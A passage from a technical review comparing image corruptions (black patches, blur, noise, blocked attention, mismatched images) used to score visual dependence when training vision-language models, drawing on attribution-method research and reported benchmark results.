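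They also searched for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, and for the smallest region whose retention keeps it high. The removal search produced more artifacts. They suspect that lowering a label's probability is easier because the change can raise any of the 999 other labels instead. A removal-based reward also increases when the probability falls, so it should be easy to raise by accident, through anything that confuses the model in the absent state.

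Unlike cruder fills, infill can put the removed evidence back. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generator paints new snow in its place. The classifier's output stays the same, so the test wrongly suggests that the classifier didn't use the snow.

A reward based on infill should likewise be small when the model reads anything that the rest of the image implies. A small reward is right if the aim is to measure what a region adds to the rest of the input, but it is too small if the aim is to encourage the model to look at the region.

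### Less information usually means a stranger input

Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacement values on a standard image classifier, with more than 2,000 images and over 15 attribution methods. The ranking of methods in the deletion test changed with the replacement value.

They then measured two properties that a good replacement should have. It should remove information, measured by the fall in the network's raw output scores, and it should keep the image close to the training images, measured by the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images. The two measures may overlap, since an unfamiliar image can itself lower the output scores, but the pattern fits the other findings.

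The network also assigned confident labels to most images that were fully blank or scrambled. If a vision-language model behaves the same way, a black canvas could itself act as evidence, for instance by making "night" or "nothing" more likely.

Their experiments also give a reason to distrust agreement between rewards that use different corruptions. The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable across replacement values, but about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. They conclude that the test mostly favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Two rewards with different corruptions might agree because both favour the same thing.

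### Should the replacement be neutral?

Picard and colleagues propose designing a replacement for each network. They optimise an image until the activations in the layer just before the output are as close to zero as possible, so that the network has almost nothing to base a label on. The resulting images looked very different across nine networks, which suggests that no single image is empty for all of them. In their tests, this method gave a better compromise than the standard replacements between removing information and keeping the input from being strange to the network.

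In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a replacement should lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output does not favor one label over another. They give a procedure to search for such a point for each input, but tested it only on synthetic data.

Neutrality is the wrong requirement for a reward, though it is sensible for explaining why a classifier chose one label over another. The fair absent state gives the average of the model's predictions over the evidence that could have been there, and that average is rarely neutral. In the apple example, the fair probabilities without the photograph were 0.8 for "red" and 0.1 for "green", whereas a neutral state might give each 0.45.

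Suppose the photograph shows a red apple and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8. The fair dependence score is zero, because the model would give "red" the same probability without the photograph. The neutral state gives log(0.8/0.45), or 0.58. Now suppose the apple is green and the model gives "green" 0.8. The fair score is 2.08, but the neutral state again gives 0.58. A reward with a neutral absent state would therefore be the same for repeating a stereotype as for correctly contradicting it.

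No replacement value has proved best in general. Morasso and colleagues review earlier comparisons in which different values gave different attributions for the same network, including one in which average colours worked better than zeros. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *BEE*, found that different replacement values score best on different evaluation metrics. Their method learns which kind of replacement does best on the chosen metric, generates several explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one. It beat 13 other methods across eight metrics, but this is less surprising because it optimises each metric directly. The equivalent in training would be to choose the corruption that gives the best benchmark result. Doing so may well improve that result, but it would not show that the corruption measures grounding.

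Sarpong and Commey respond to the lack of a single best choice by asking for better reporting. They describe each attribution method by up to five choices, including the reference input, and propose a ten-item checklist for publications. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If rewards behave similarly, rewards computed with two different corruptions will often rank the same responses differently, and GRPO would reinforce different responses depending on which corruption is used.

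### How much of the drop is lost information?

A classifier may fail on a damaged image because the damage removed information it needs or because it was never trained on such damage. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance, then replaced the most important ones with the mean colour. Next, they trained a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measured its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network was trained on this kind of damage, a drop in its accuracy points to lost information.

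They did this for 18 attribution methods, three image collections and several levels of damage, with five training runs each. The most useful result for rewards comes from the control condition, where they removed 90% of the pixels at random.

| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed, new network trained on such images | 63.53% |
| 90% of pixels removed, original network | 0.5% |

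Without retraining, accuracy falls by 76 percentage points. Retraining recovers 63 of them, so at least four fifths of the drop occurred because the original network couldn't handle the damaged inputs, not because the information was gone.

Measuring how much accuracy drops when inputs are removed can mislead if the model isn't retrained. In a small synthetic experiment, Hooker and colleagues used data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and removed the useless ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly anyway, as if those inputs mattered. A retrained model's accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the useful ones. With real images, the basic attribution methods they tested did no better than a random ranking after retraining, though two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

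The experiment suggests that much of a reward's dependence score may be absent-state error if the model has never trained on images with the same corruption. The proportion should be smaller for most current methods. They black out squares, which leaves intact pieces of the picture between them, while the experiment removed scattered pixels, which ruins the texture of the whole picture. Vision-language models have also seen a wider variety of images than an ImageNet classifier.

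Retraining has its own limit when two inputs carry the same information. If the original model uses only one, a model retrained without it can use the other. ROAR then measures no drop in accuracy, even though the attribution method correctly identified the input that the original model used. A scorer trained on masked images should have the same limit. In the geometry problem where the angle appeared in both the text and the diagram, for example, it could get the angle from the text when the diagram was masked.

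### When the mask gives the answer away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution method selects exactly the object's pixels, which are then blackened. A retrained network can still learn that a black shape on the left means "left", so its accuracy stays high and the test rates the good attribution method as bad.

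They separate the effects with an identity. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the fill:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the label that remains in the filled image. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add beyond the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the label in the mask's shape alone. The third term offsets the second, but only if the mask is hard to make out in the filled image.

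In the left-or-right example with two equally likely labels, the remaining pixels add no information about the label beyond what the mask gives, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the label completely, so the second is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The mask is easy to see as a black shape in the filled image, so the third is 0. The filled image therefore still contains all 0.693 nats of information about the label, even though the object is missing.

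The remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gap so that its outline is hard to detect. With this fill, skipping the retraining made little difference to the results, and the procedure needed only about 1% of the computation.

When a reward is computed by masking random patches, their position doesn't reveal the answer, but a mask around an annotated object can. If the question is which side of the road a cyclist is on, the position of the black rectangle gives the answer, and a model that can use this clue will stay confident when the cyclist is masked. Its grounded answer would then receive almost no reward. The effect should be weak at first, since the model hasn't learned to use the rectangles as clues, and stronger if training includes masked images. The problem should be smaller for questions about what an object is than for questions about where it is, although a tight outline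 can also reveal the object's shape.

Neither test settles which attribution method is best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry attribution maps. A designer who used these tests to choose which regions a reward should hide would probably choose regions that are too broad.

### Missingness bias

A damaged image can also push a network towards particular answers, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues named missingness bias in a 2022 paper. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) summarises and extends their findings. The bias varied with the amount of input removed, and attributions from strongly biased models failed standard robustness tests.

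In a medical example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, and still finds it when only part of the relevant area is visible. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan instead, its answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Errors across the dataset also tend towards "healthy", even when the masks avoid the central area where tumours usually are.

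The same bias in a vision-language model would distort a reward. If black squares make the model more likely to answer "no", every "yes" answer gets a larger dependence score, whatever the image shows. Training would then probably shift the model towards "yes", at least where the accuracy reward doesn't prevent it.

Whether a removed input needs a replacement value depends partly on the model's architecture. A convolutional network needs a number for every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each as a token, so a designer can leave patches out altogether, and Jain and colleagues adapted one to do this. The network in the tumour example was also a vision transformer, but it was still misled because it received black patches instead of having patches left out. Built-in support for missing inputs isn't always reliable either. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost,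 a decision-tree method that accepts missing values, and found that using this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

The usual measure of missingness bias is the KL divergence between how often the network predicts each label on damaged images and how often it does on the originals. This measure can be positive even for a perfect predictor, which matters for rewards. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the damage hides everything. A perfect predictor then gives "healthy" a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top label is "healthy" for 100% of the damaged scans, compared with 60% of the originals. The measured bias is 0.51, although the predictor has no absent-state error.

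Averaging probabilities instead of counting top labels fixes this, and the result connects directly to the error term from the previous section. Fair absent-state predictions must average out, over the whole dataset, to the same probabilities as the predictions with full images. Averaging also can't increase the KL divergence between two sets of distributions. In the earlier notation, and with masks chosen at random, it follows that

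$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{E}[p_E] \parallel \mathbb{E}[q_V]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_V \parallel q_V)$$

The right side is the absent-state error, which is hard to measure. The left side needs only the average prediction with full images and the average prediction with masked ones. In the two-image example where half the masks left the answer visible, the error was 1.014 and the bound was 0.830. A large value proves that the absent state is bad, but a bad absent state can also give a small value, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The check is useful only when many questions share a set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".

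### A cheap correction

Sridhar and colleagues found that much of the bias was easy to remove. Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its raw output scores $z$ on damaged inputs:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

MCal fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for a damaged input matches the label the network gave the original input. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The paper recommends a separate correction for each level of damage. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often did as well as or better than retraining the network on damaged inputs, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

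MCal is a very small version of the surrogate scorer from the previous section. It has only 20 adjustable numbers for a multiple-choice question with four options, so correcting the absent state of a multiple-choice reward should take little compute. For a reward, MCal should be fitted to match the network's full distribution on the original input, because matching only the top label would discard the network's confidence.

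Free text is harder because, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $W$ alone would have 22.5 billion entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn about overfitting in such cases and suggest scaling each score separately, which needs far fewer parameters. It is unclear how much of a vision-language model's bias this would remove. Adjusting the output also cannot restore details that the network failed to extract from the visible patches.

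### Explanations leave the model fixed

If blur overstates the importance of fine detail, a heat map made with it is misleading but doesn't change the model. A reward does change the model, in whatever direction raises the score, so training should amplify each artifact. The model should learn to mention more small details if the reward uses blur, and to describe more scenery if it uses borrowed images.

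Fong and Vedaldi's search for the smallest deletion is the closest parallel in the attribution literature to training on a removal-based reward, because it directly optimised a removal score. The optimiser could change only the mask, yet it still found masks that lowered the score without deleting the object. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser changes the network, which has billions of parameters. Fong and Vedaldi limited the problem by randomly shifting the mask and forcing it to be coarse and smooth. The equivalent for a reward would be to vary the corruption during training, so that no single artifact consistently raises the reward.

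Measurements of a replacement value can go out of date, just as a surrogate scorer can. An image that is neutral for the network at the start of training may not be neutral after 1,000 updates, and a fitted correction like MCal may no longer be accurate.

Replacement values can be less of a problem for a reward than the attribution results suggest, though, because GRPO only compares responses to the same question. If a black canvas lowers the log-probability of every response by the same amount, the error cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Attribution methods don't have this step. Only the error that all responses share cancels, and the subtraction doesn't help when the divergence is a separate term in the loss.

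## Choosing an image corruption: its kind, strength and place

Corrupting an image involves choosing the kind of damage, how much of the image it covers and where it falls. Training runs for five methods from 2025 and 2026 vary one of these choices and hold the others roughly fixed. Only PAPO trains the model to increase the dependence score. The other four methods use the score to decide how strongly to update the model on each token, so their results indicate whether a corruption picks out useful tokens, not what happens when training increases the score.

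### Patches, noise, blur and a blank canvas

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using VPPO with each of four corruptions. VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The training data was ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 maths, science and chart questions with checkable answers. The averages below cover eight benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per question. Two of the benchmarks, MathVerse and Geometry3K, pair maths questions with diagrams.

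| Corruption | Setting | Average | MathVerse | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 14 × 14 pixels, each black with probability 0.5 | 57.5% | 71.6% | 46.5% |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 189 on a 0–255 scale | 56.5% | 70.2% | 43.9% |
| Gaussian blur | Radius 6 | 56.4% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Grey canvas | Whole image mid-grey | 56.4% | 71.0% | 43.3% |

DAPO, the comparison method, averaged 55.0%. Black patches came first on six of the eight benchmarks and were 0.1 points behind the best result on the other two. The order of the remaining three corruptions isn't meaningful because they are within 0.1 points of each other.

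Huang and colleagues also selected tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction, which requires no corrupted image, and reached 56.0% at the best setting. Noise, blur and the grey canvas scored only about half a point higher. Unlike the entropy version, those runs also used VPPO's other component, the factor that scales whole responses.

Huang and colleagues suggest that masking patches works well because the model's vision encoder also divides the image into patches, and because missing patches force the model to reason from partial evidence. The second reason doesn't fit the method, because in VPPO the model writes its answers with the full image in view and never trains on the masked one. The masked image is used only to compute the scores, which determine which tokens the update uses and how much weight each response gets. A better explanation would have to account for why black patches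 give more useful scores.

The likely problem with noise is that too much of the picture survives. Huang and colleagues chose the standard deviation so that about half the pixels would reach the maximum or minimum value and "lose" their content, but a white pixel at the maximum is still white. If the program cuts values off at 0 and 255, white areas average about 187 after the noise and black areas about 68, with single pixels varying around those averages by a standard deviation of about 90. Averaging over a three-by-three square reduces this to about 30, so black lines on white paper remain easy to find.

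Wang and colleagues rejected pixel noise for PAPO on the same grounds, that it tends to leave a picture's content recognisable even at high levels. Their evidence is an illustration comparing a noisy picture with masked ones, not a training run. The one-point gap in VPPO is closer to a test, but VPPO uses the score differently.

### A second comparison, with a newer model

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, compared five corruptions on Qwen3-VL-8B with the same training data. Their method, RVCO, gives every token some weight and makes the weights in a response add up to a fixed total, 40% of its length. The weights depend on how far the log-probability of each written token shifts under the corrupted image. If $\Delta$ is the log-probability with the corrupted image minus the log-probability with the original, the score is

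$$d = e^{\Delta} - \Delta - 1$$

The score is zero when the corruption makes no difference and positive for a shift in either direction, but it is higher when a word's probability rises than when it falls by the same factor. In the example of the green apple, "green" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 without the photograph and scores 1.20, while "red" rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and scores 4.92. Weighted by the probabilities with the photograph, the scores average to the KL divergence of 1.46. A corruption that suggests content of its own can therefore give a lot of weight to the words it makes more likely. RVCO limits this by capping the score at 10, compressing it with a logarithm and standardising it within each response.

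Patch masking at 50% gave 66.8%, noise 66.3%, cutout (which removes a block of the picture) 66.1%, blur 66.0% and "grayscale attenuation" 65.4%. In the same setup, GRPO scored 59.2% and VPPO 65.7%. These figures are the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts, so their levels aren't comparable with VPPO's averages. Training time doesn't distinguish the corruptions either, because each added about 4% to GRPO's.

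The grayscale result is odd. Qiu and colleagues don't describe the operation or give strengths for any of the four alternatives to patches. If it only removes colour, it leaves a black-and-white diagram unchanged. Every token then scores zero, so all the weights are equal, as in ordinary GRPO apart from a constant factor. Yet the grayscale run finished 6.2 points above GRPO. Either the operation removes more than colour, or much of RVCO's gain comes from something other than good dependence scores. A run with equal weights and the rest of RVCO unchanged would distinguish these explanations, but the ablations don't include one.

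### The widest comparison, including the wrong picture

Feng (2026), in *VC-OPD*, tested nine corruptions in on-policy distillation. In this kind of training a small "student" model writes the answers and a larger "teacher" assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The student then becomes more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write the others. VC-OPD has the teacher score every answer twice, with the original image and with a corrupted one, and turns the difference $\Delta_t$ (now the original minus the corrupted log-probability) into a weight:

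$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_t - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ a threshold and $T$ a constant that sets how sharply the weight rises. A final step rescales the weights to sum to the number of tokens. The corrupted image can make an update larger or smaller but can't reverse it.

The advantage of this arrangement over the RL methods is that the teacher stays fixed, so nothing the student learns can alter the absent-state prediction. Any error in that prediction comes from the teacher and doesn't grow during training.

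The experiment again used ViRL39K, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the student and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the teacher. The columns below give average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks, on three that Feng groups as visual, and on all seven.

| Corruption | Setting | Maths | Visual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain distillation | 48.80% | 43.77% | 46.64% |
| Random dropout | Not stated | 49.86% | 46.20% | 48.29% |
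| Patch dropout | 20% | 49.72% | 45.98% | 48.12% |
| Patch dropout | 60% | 50.45% | 46.76% | 48.87% |
| Patch dropout | 100% | 49.20% | 45.55% | 47.64% |
| Gaussian blur | 31 × 31 kernel, standard deviation 10 | 50.06% | 46.35% | 48.47% |
| One connected region | 60% of the area | 50.30% | 46.55% | 48.69% |
| Object erasing | Random objects | 49.62% | 45.70% | 47.94% |
| Saliency-guided masking | Most salient regions | 50.40% | 46.83% | 48.87% |
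| Mismatched image | Another question's picture | 47.22% | 41.05% | 44.36% |

VC-OPD first trains the student on correct answers written by a teacher. Plain distillation skips this warm start, so a better baseline is the student trained with the warm start but no corrupted image, which reached 47.37%. Compared with that baseline, 60% patch dropout adds 1.5 points, blur adds 1.1 and full masking adds only 0.3.

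The mismatched image is the only corruption that clearly did harm, finishing 3.0 points below the warm-started student and 2.3 below plain distillation. Feng explains that unrelated evidence is not a suitable counterfactual, which is true but doesn't explain why it should do worse than no counterfactual at all. If the wrong image had only made the weights noisy, the drop would probably have been small. In VPPO, updating on a random 40% of tokens scored only 0.2 points lower than updating on all of them. A drop of three points suggests that the weights systematically favoured the wrong tokens.

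An example shows how that could happen. Suppose the question shows a triangle with a 50° angle and the mismatched image is a bar chart. "Triangle", "side", "vertex" and other geometry words become very unlikely, so they get large weights although the student probably had no trouble with them. Meanwhile, the number 50 may stay fairly probable because the chart has a 50 on its axis. The response also contradicts the teacher's image, so once the first few words have established the subject, the teacher may predict from the text alone, which would leave later tokens with almost no weight. Nobody has checked which tokens the mismatched image favoured, so this is a guess.

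The pictures came from other questions in the same training batch, so they were unrelated to the question, as in an interventional average. Feng scored each response against a single borrowed picture instead of averaging the teacher's predictions over many. The result is evidence against using a single unrelated picture, but much weaker evidence about using a picture chosen to fit the question.

### How much of the picture to hide

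Three methods were tested with different shares of patches masked. The PAPO column shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model with a weight of 0.01 on the masking term. MikeWangWZHL's project page has the fullest copy of PAPO's results. The middle column shows Li and colleagues' results for PRPO, their token-weighting method.

| Share hidden | PAPO | PRPO | VC-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | 48.12% |
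| 40% | 48.78% | 57.5% | – |
| 60% | 49.26% | 60.2% | 48.87% |
| 80% | 48.87% | 59.8% | – |
| 100% | 48.51% | – | 47.64% |

GRPO without masking reached 47.92% in the PAPO comparison, so every ratio helped a little. All three methods did best at 60%. If the ratio made no difference and the three comparisons were independent, with four, three and three ratios tested, the chance of 60% scoring best in all of them would be 1 in 36. The agreement is better evidence than any single column, but it is weaker than it looks because PAPO came first, and the later methods were probably developed from its ratio, with their other settings tuned around it.

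In the PAPO column, the advantage of 60% masking also comes entirely from four benchmarks. On the five that Wang and colleagues class as general, 40%, 60% and 80% masking all scored between 52.5% and 52.6%. On the four vision-dependent ones, 60% scored 45.2%, against 44.1% and 44.2% for the other two ratios. A four-point change on one of these benchmarks would move their average by one point. The counting benchmark among them changed by nearly seven points between GRPO and PAPO's best 3B run, so it could account for the difference alone.

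Another difficulty with carrying a ratio from one dataset to another is that larger pieces of evidence are less likely to disappear completely. When each patch disappears independently with probability $\rho$, a piece covering $k$ patches disappears completely with probability $\rho^k$.

| Patches covered by the evidence | 40% masking | 60% masking | 80% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
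| 4 | 2.6% | 13% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 13% |

An angle label 28 pixels square covers four 14-pixel patches if it lines up with the grid, and touches nine if it doesn't. At double the resolution it covers at least 16, and 60% masking removes it completely about once in 3,500 tries. A label can become unreadable long before its last patch is masked, so the evidence is lost more often than this. Still, the same ratio is a much weaker corruption on large images, and it hides small details far more often than large shapes. A designer with high-resolution documents will probably need larger patches or a higher ratio than PAPO used.

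Masking one connected region avoids this dependence on the patch grid, since a small label inside the region is completely hidden at any resolution. Feng's version came within 0.2 points of patch dropout. The drawback is that the mask covers some parts of the picture more often than others. A square block that covers 60% of a square picture always covers the centre but rarely covers the corners.

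### Why hiding everything may work less well

Full masking performed worst among the ratios in PAPO and in VC-OPD, and VPPO's grey canvas scored 1.1 points lower than its half-masked images. In theory, full masking should be the cleanest choice. It hides all the evidence, so if the model's prediction without the picture is right, the score measures all the information the picture supplies.

Wang and colleagues argue that a completely black image encourages the model to attend to the picture "regardless of its content". The score then compares having a picture with having none, so any behaviour that depends on there being a picture raises it. For example, a model might assign a high probability to 90° for the unknown angle whenever it receives a diagram, but not when it receives a black canvas. Its "90" would then have a high dependence score for every diagram, including those that show 50°.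 When the corrupted image keeps 40% of its patches visible, the model can usually detect a diagram in both versions, so the same habit raises the score much less.

Partial masking doesn't completely prevent this, because a model could learn to treat black squares as the signal instead of an all-black canvas. The accuracy reward also discourages the habit, because "90" is often wrong. Wang and colleagues found that full blackening made training collapse sooner, which fits their explanation, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm it.

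It also can't explain the results for VPPO and VC-OPD. Neither method rewards a higher score, and VC-OPD's teacher doesn't learn anything. The problem there is more likely to be which tokens score highest. Suppose a response contains the word "triangle", which any few patches of the diagram would support, and the number "50", which depends on a label inside a single patch. Both have a probability of 0.9 with the full picture. On a blank canvas, "triangle" falls to 0.3 and "50" to 0.05, so they score 1.10 and 2.89. With 60% masking, "triangle" stays at, say, 0.85 and scores 0.06. The label disappears 60% of the time, so "50" scores 1.73 on average. The score for "50" is therefore 2.6 times that for "triangle" on a blank canvas, but about 30 times with 60% masking.

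So partial masking subtracts what the model can get from a partly masked image and leaves what requires finer detail. That seems a sensible way to direct updates if the model already recognises triangles but misreads labels. It would be the wrong way to train a model that mistakes the general scene, where full masking might well be better.

Partial masking makes the reward partly random. VPPO draws a separate mask for each response and blacks out half the patches, so a token that depends on one patch keeps its evidence half the time and then scores near zero. This should mostly average out over eight responses to a question and two passes through the data, but the rewards in any single update depend partly on which patches happened to be blacked out.

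### Where the mask falls

Much of what random masks hide is irrelevant, such as sky or blank paper. PAPO and VC-OPD both tried hiding the parts that matter instead.

Wang and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on unlabelled images, to find the patches that received the most attention, and blackened the top 60%. The 3B model scored 48.42% with these masks and 49.26% with random ones. The 7B model scored 60.47% and 60.86% respectively, against 58.78% for GRPO. Random masking scored higher for both models, and it needs no second network. In VC-OPD, however, saliency-guided and random patches both scored 48.87%.

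Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that salient masks cover whole objects, so the model learns to attend to every object instead of only the informative ones. A simpler explanation may be that these masks hide too much. Most of a line drawing is blank paper, so masking the 60% of patches that a saliency detector ranks highest probably hides nearly all the ink, which would amount to masking the whole image. The 3B results fit this explanation. Salient masks gave 52.13% on the general benchmarks and 43.78% on the vision-dependent ones, while a fully black image gave 52.13% and 43.98%. If this explanation is right, the experiment changed the strength of the corruption as well as its place, and a fair test would mask only the most salient patches, perhaps 20% or 30% of the total.

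It might also reconcile the two studies. Feng doesn't say how much of the picture the saliency masks covered, and a smaller area would avoid the problem. The two methods also differ in that PAPO raises the score of the model being trained, while VC-OPD takes the score from a fixed teacher.

In VC-OPD, erasing whole objects at random did worse than either, at 47.94%. That isn't surprising on this dataset, because an object detector has little to find in a geometry figure, and the object erased from a photograph is often not the one the question asks about.

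Faithful-MR1 takes targeted masking furthest, hiding only annotated regions to find image-dependent tokens. VisualFLIP's exploratory reward uses a similarly narrow mask. Such a mask always covers the label in question, whereas 60% random masking would completely cover a four-patch label only 13% of the time. It also leaves the rest of the picture intact, so general words like "triangle" reliably score low and the masked image is closer to a normal input.

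Annotated masks require a person or another model to mark the region for every question, and they ignore evidence outside that region. A diagram often states the same fact twice, for instance by a printed length and by the grid it is drawn on, and a box around the length leaves the grid visible. The position of the box can also give away an answer such as "left", as in the attribution tests, and the method would then overlook a token it should find. Random masks avoid this problem. The PAPO and VC-OPD experiments compare random masks with salient ones, not with annotated ones, so they don't show whether annotation is worth the extra work.

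### Comparing the results with the attribution research

Some of what the attribution literature suggested has held up. Noise that leaves the picture legible should understate dependence, and noise came behind patches in both studies that tried it. Borrowed images tend to overstate the importance of background, and the mismatched image was the worst corruption in any of the tables. Picard and colleagues found that replacements which remove more information also take the image further from the training data, and a best ratio somewhere in the middle is what such a trade-off would produce. (The example of "triangle" and "50" would produce it too.)

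Black square patches beat blur by 1.1 points in VPPO, 0.8 in RVCO and 0.4 in VC-OPD, although Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur to constant colours because hard edges create artefacts. The artefacts may matter less here because these methods mostly need the tokens in the right order. VPPO takes the top 40% and RVCO standardises within the response, so an artefact that inflates every score in a response by a similar amount does little damage. PAPO adds the score itself to the objective, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it, and nobody has published a comparison of blur and patches for it.

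The comparison was also unequal, because patch masking used a sensible ratio while each study tried blur at only one strength. In VC-OPD, blur beat patch dropout at ratios of 20% and 100%, so even there the advantage of patches depends on the ratio.

Blur should also favour fine detail over layout, but the benchmark scores don't show this. In VPPO, blur was second best on Geometry3K and last on MathVerse, although both depend on reading labelled diagrams.

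Another prediction was that a model trained with one corruption would look better grounded when the test uses the same one. Qiu and colleagues trained with patch masking and then measured accuracy on damaged test images. RVCO's lead over GRPO was 7.9 points with 15% of patches missing, 6.7 with blur, 7.6 with noise and 8.1 with an unfamiliar crop, close to its 7.6-point lead on clean images. These results show no particular advantage on missing patches. But they measure only accuracy, and a model that answers correctly with part of the image missing may be reading the rest more carefully or guessing better from the question.

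None of the comparisons changes the colour of the patches while keeping the mask the same, so the blindness to dark areas remains untested. Such an experiment would be easy to run. On black-and-white diagrams, white patches would erase a line without leaving a visible square. The input would look more natural, but the model might then respond as if the diagram never had a label there.

### How far to trust differences of a point

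Most of the gaps above are about one point, and none of the tables for VPPO, RVCO, VC-OPD or PAPO shows how much results vary across repeated training runs. VPPO averages eight answers per question, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training.

VPPO's other experiments show roughly how much its results vary. With 8, 12 and 16 responses per question, the averages were 57.5%, 57.4% and 57.7%. The DAPO comparison averaged 55.0% at two neighbouring strengths of the entropy penalty. If small changes usually move the average by a few tenths of a point, the one-point lead of black patches is probably real for that model and dataset, though small. Reducing the responses from eight to five also lowered the average by one point. Replacing KL divergence with the fall in the written token's probability lowered it by 7.2 points, leaving VPPO well below DAPO, so how a designer measures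 the change seems to matter more than how they corrupt the image.

RVCO's results are harder to trust. One of its ablations only multiplies every weight by about 2.5. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor should mostly cancel. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 66.8% to 64.2%, a drop almost twice the gap between the best and worst corruptions. Limits on the size of the gradient may explain some of this. If they don't explain the rest, single runs of RVCO can differ by more than the whole range of the corruption table. A smaller concern is that three of the GRPO scores that Qiu and colleagues list for Qwen3-VL-4B (66.5, 65.8 and 72.3) are identical to those that Huang and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under a different metric, which may be a copying error.

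All four methods trained on ViRL39K and compared corruptions on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The three studies in which patches came first are therefore not independent confirmations, and their results mainly concern diagrams and charts. Huang and colleagues say that the best masking may depend on the task. The ranking could well differ for photographs, where texture and background matter more.

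The larger gap is that accuracy doesn't measure grounding in the image. A corruption can raise accuracy by steering updates towards numbers and other decisive tokens, whether or not the model's answers come to depend more on the image. Only Feng compared the dependence scores with human judgement. In a sample of responses, annotators marked the tokens whose correctness depends on the image, about 12% of the total. Of the 5% of tokens with the highest dependence scores, annotators had marked 58.9%. The figure was 36.5% when tokens were ranked by the gap between teacher and student, which involves no corrupted image, and 11.8% when they were ranked at random.

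That is good evidence that the score finds visual tokens, but Feng reports it only for the method as a whole, not separately for patches, blur, salient masks and the mismatched image. Repeating the measurement for each corruption would need no further training, only another scoring pass over the same annotated responses. It would show directly whether the mismatched image favoured words like "triangle" over numbers like "50".

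## Blocking access or substituting a plausible image

All the corruptions compared so far change pixels, so the vision encoder processes a damaged or unrelated picture. A designer can avoid this by blocking the language part of the model from reading the picture, leaving the picture out of the prompt, or editing it so that it still looks like an ordinary photograph.

### Blocking attention to the image

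VIGIL, the method of Xiao and colleagues, runs the model twice on the same input. The vision encoder turns the picture into image tokens once, and both passes use the same image tokens, text tokens and position numbers. Only attention differs. This is the operation through which each position in the sequence collects information from earlier positions. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw match between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is

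$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

In the "seeing" pass, $M_{ij}$ is zero for every earlier position. In the "blind" pass, VIGIL sets it to $-\infty$ in every layer whenever $i$ is a text position and $j$ is an image position, so the corresponding attention weights become zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. If a text position normally gives 60% of its attention to the image, each of its remaining weights becomes 2.5 times as large.

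For the preferred response, the loss described earlier then favours the pass with access to the image over the pass without it. The frozen reference model goes through the same two passes. VIGIL adds this loss to an ordinary DPO loss, whose rejected responses contain plausible details that aren't in the image.

Xiao and colleagues compared four blind states on the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In this part, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside objects in the picture. The scores were 84.7 with a black image, 85.6 with blur, 85.9 with a shuffled image and 86.9 with blocked attention, compared with 82.8 for DPO alone.

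They attribute the black image's last place to distribution shift, but there is another possible explanation. A black image contains no dog, so "no" is the correct answer to "Is there a dog?", and a loss that penalises confidence on the black image penalises a correct answer. Blocking attention leaves the model with no image that could make either answer correct.

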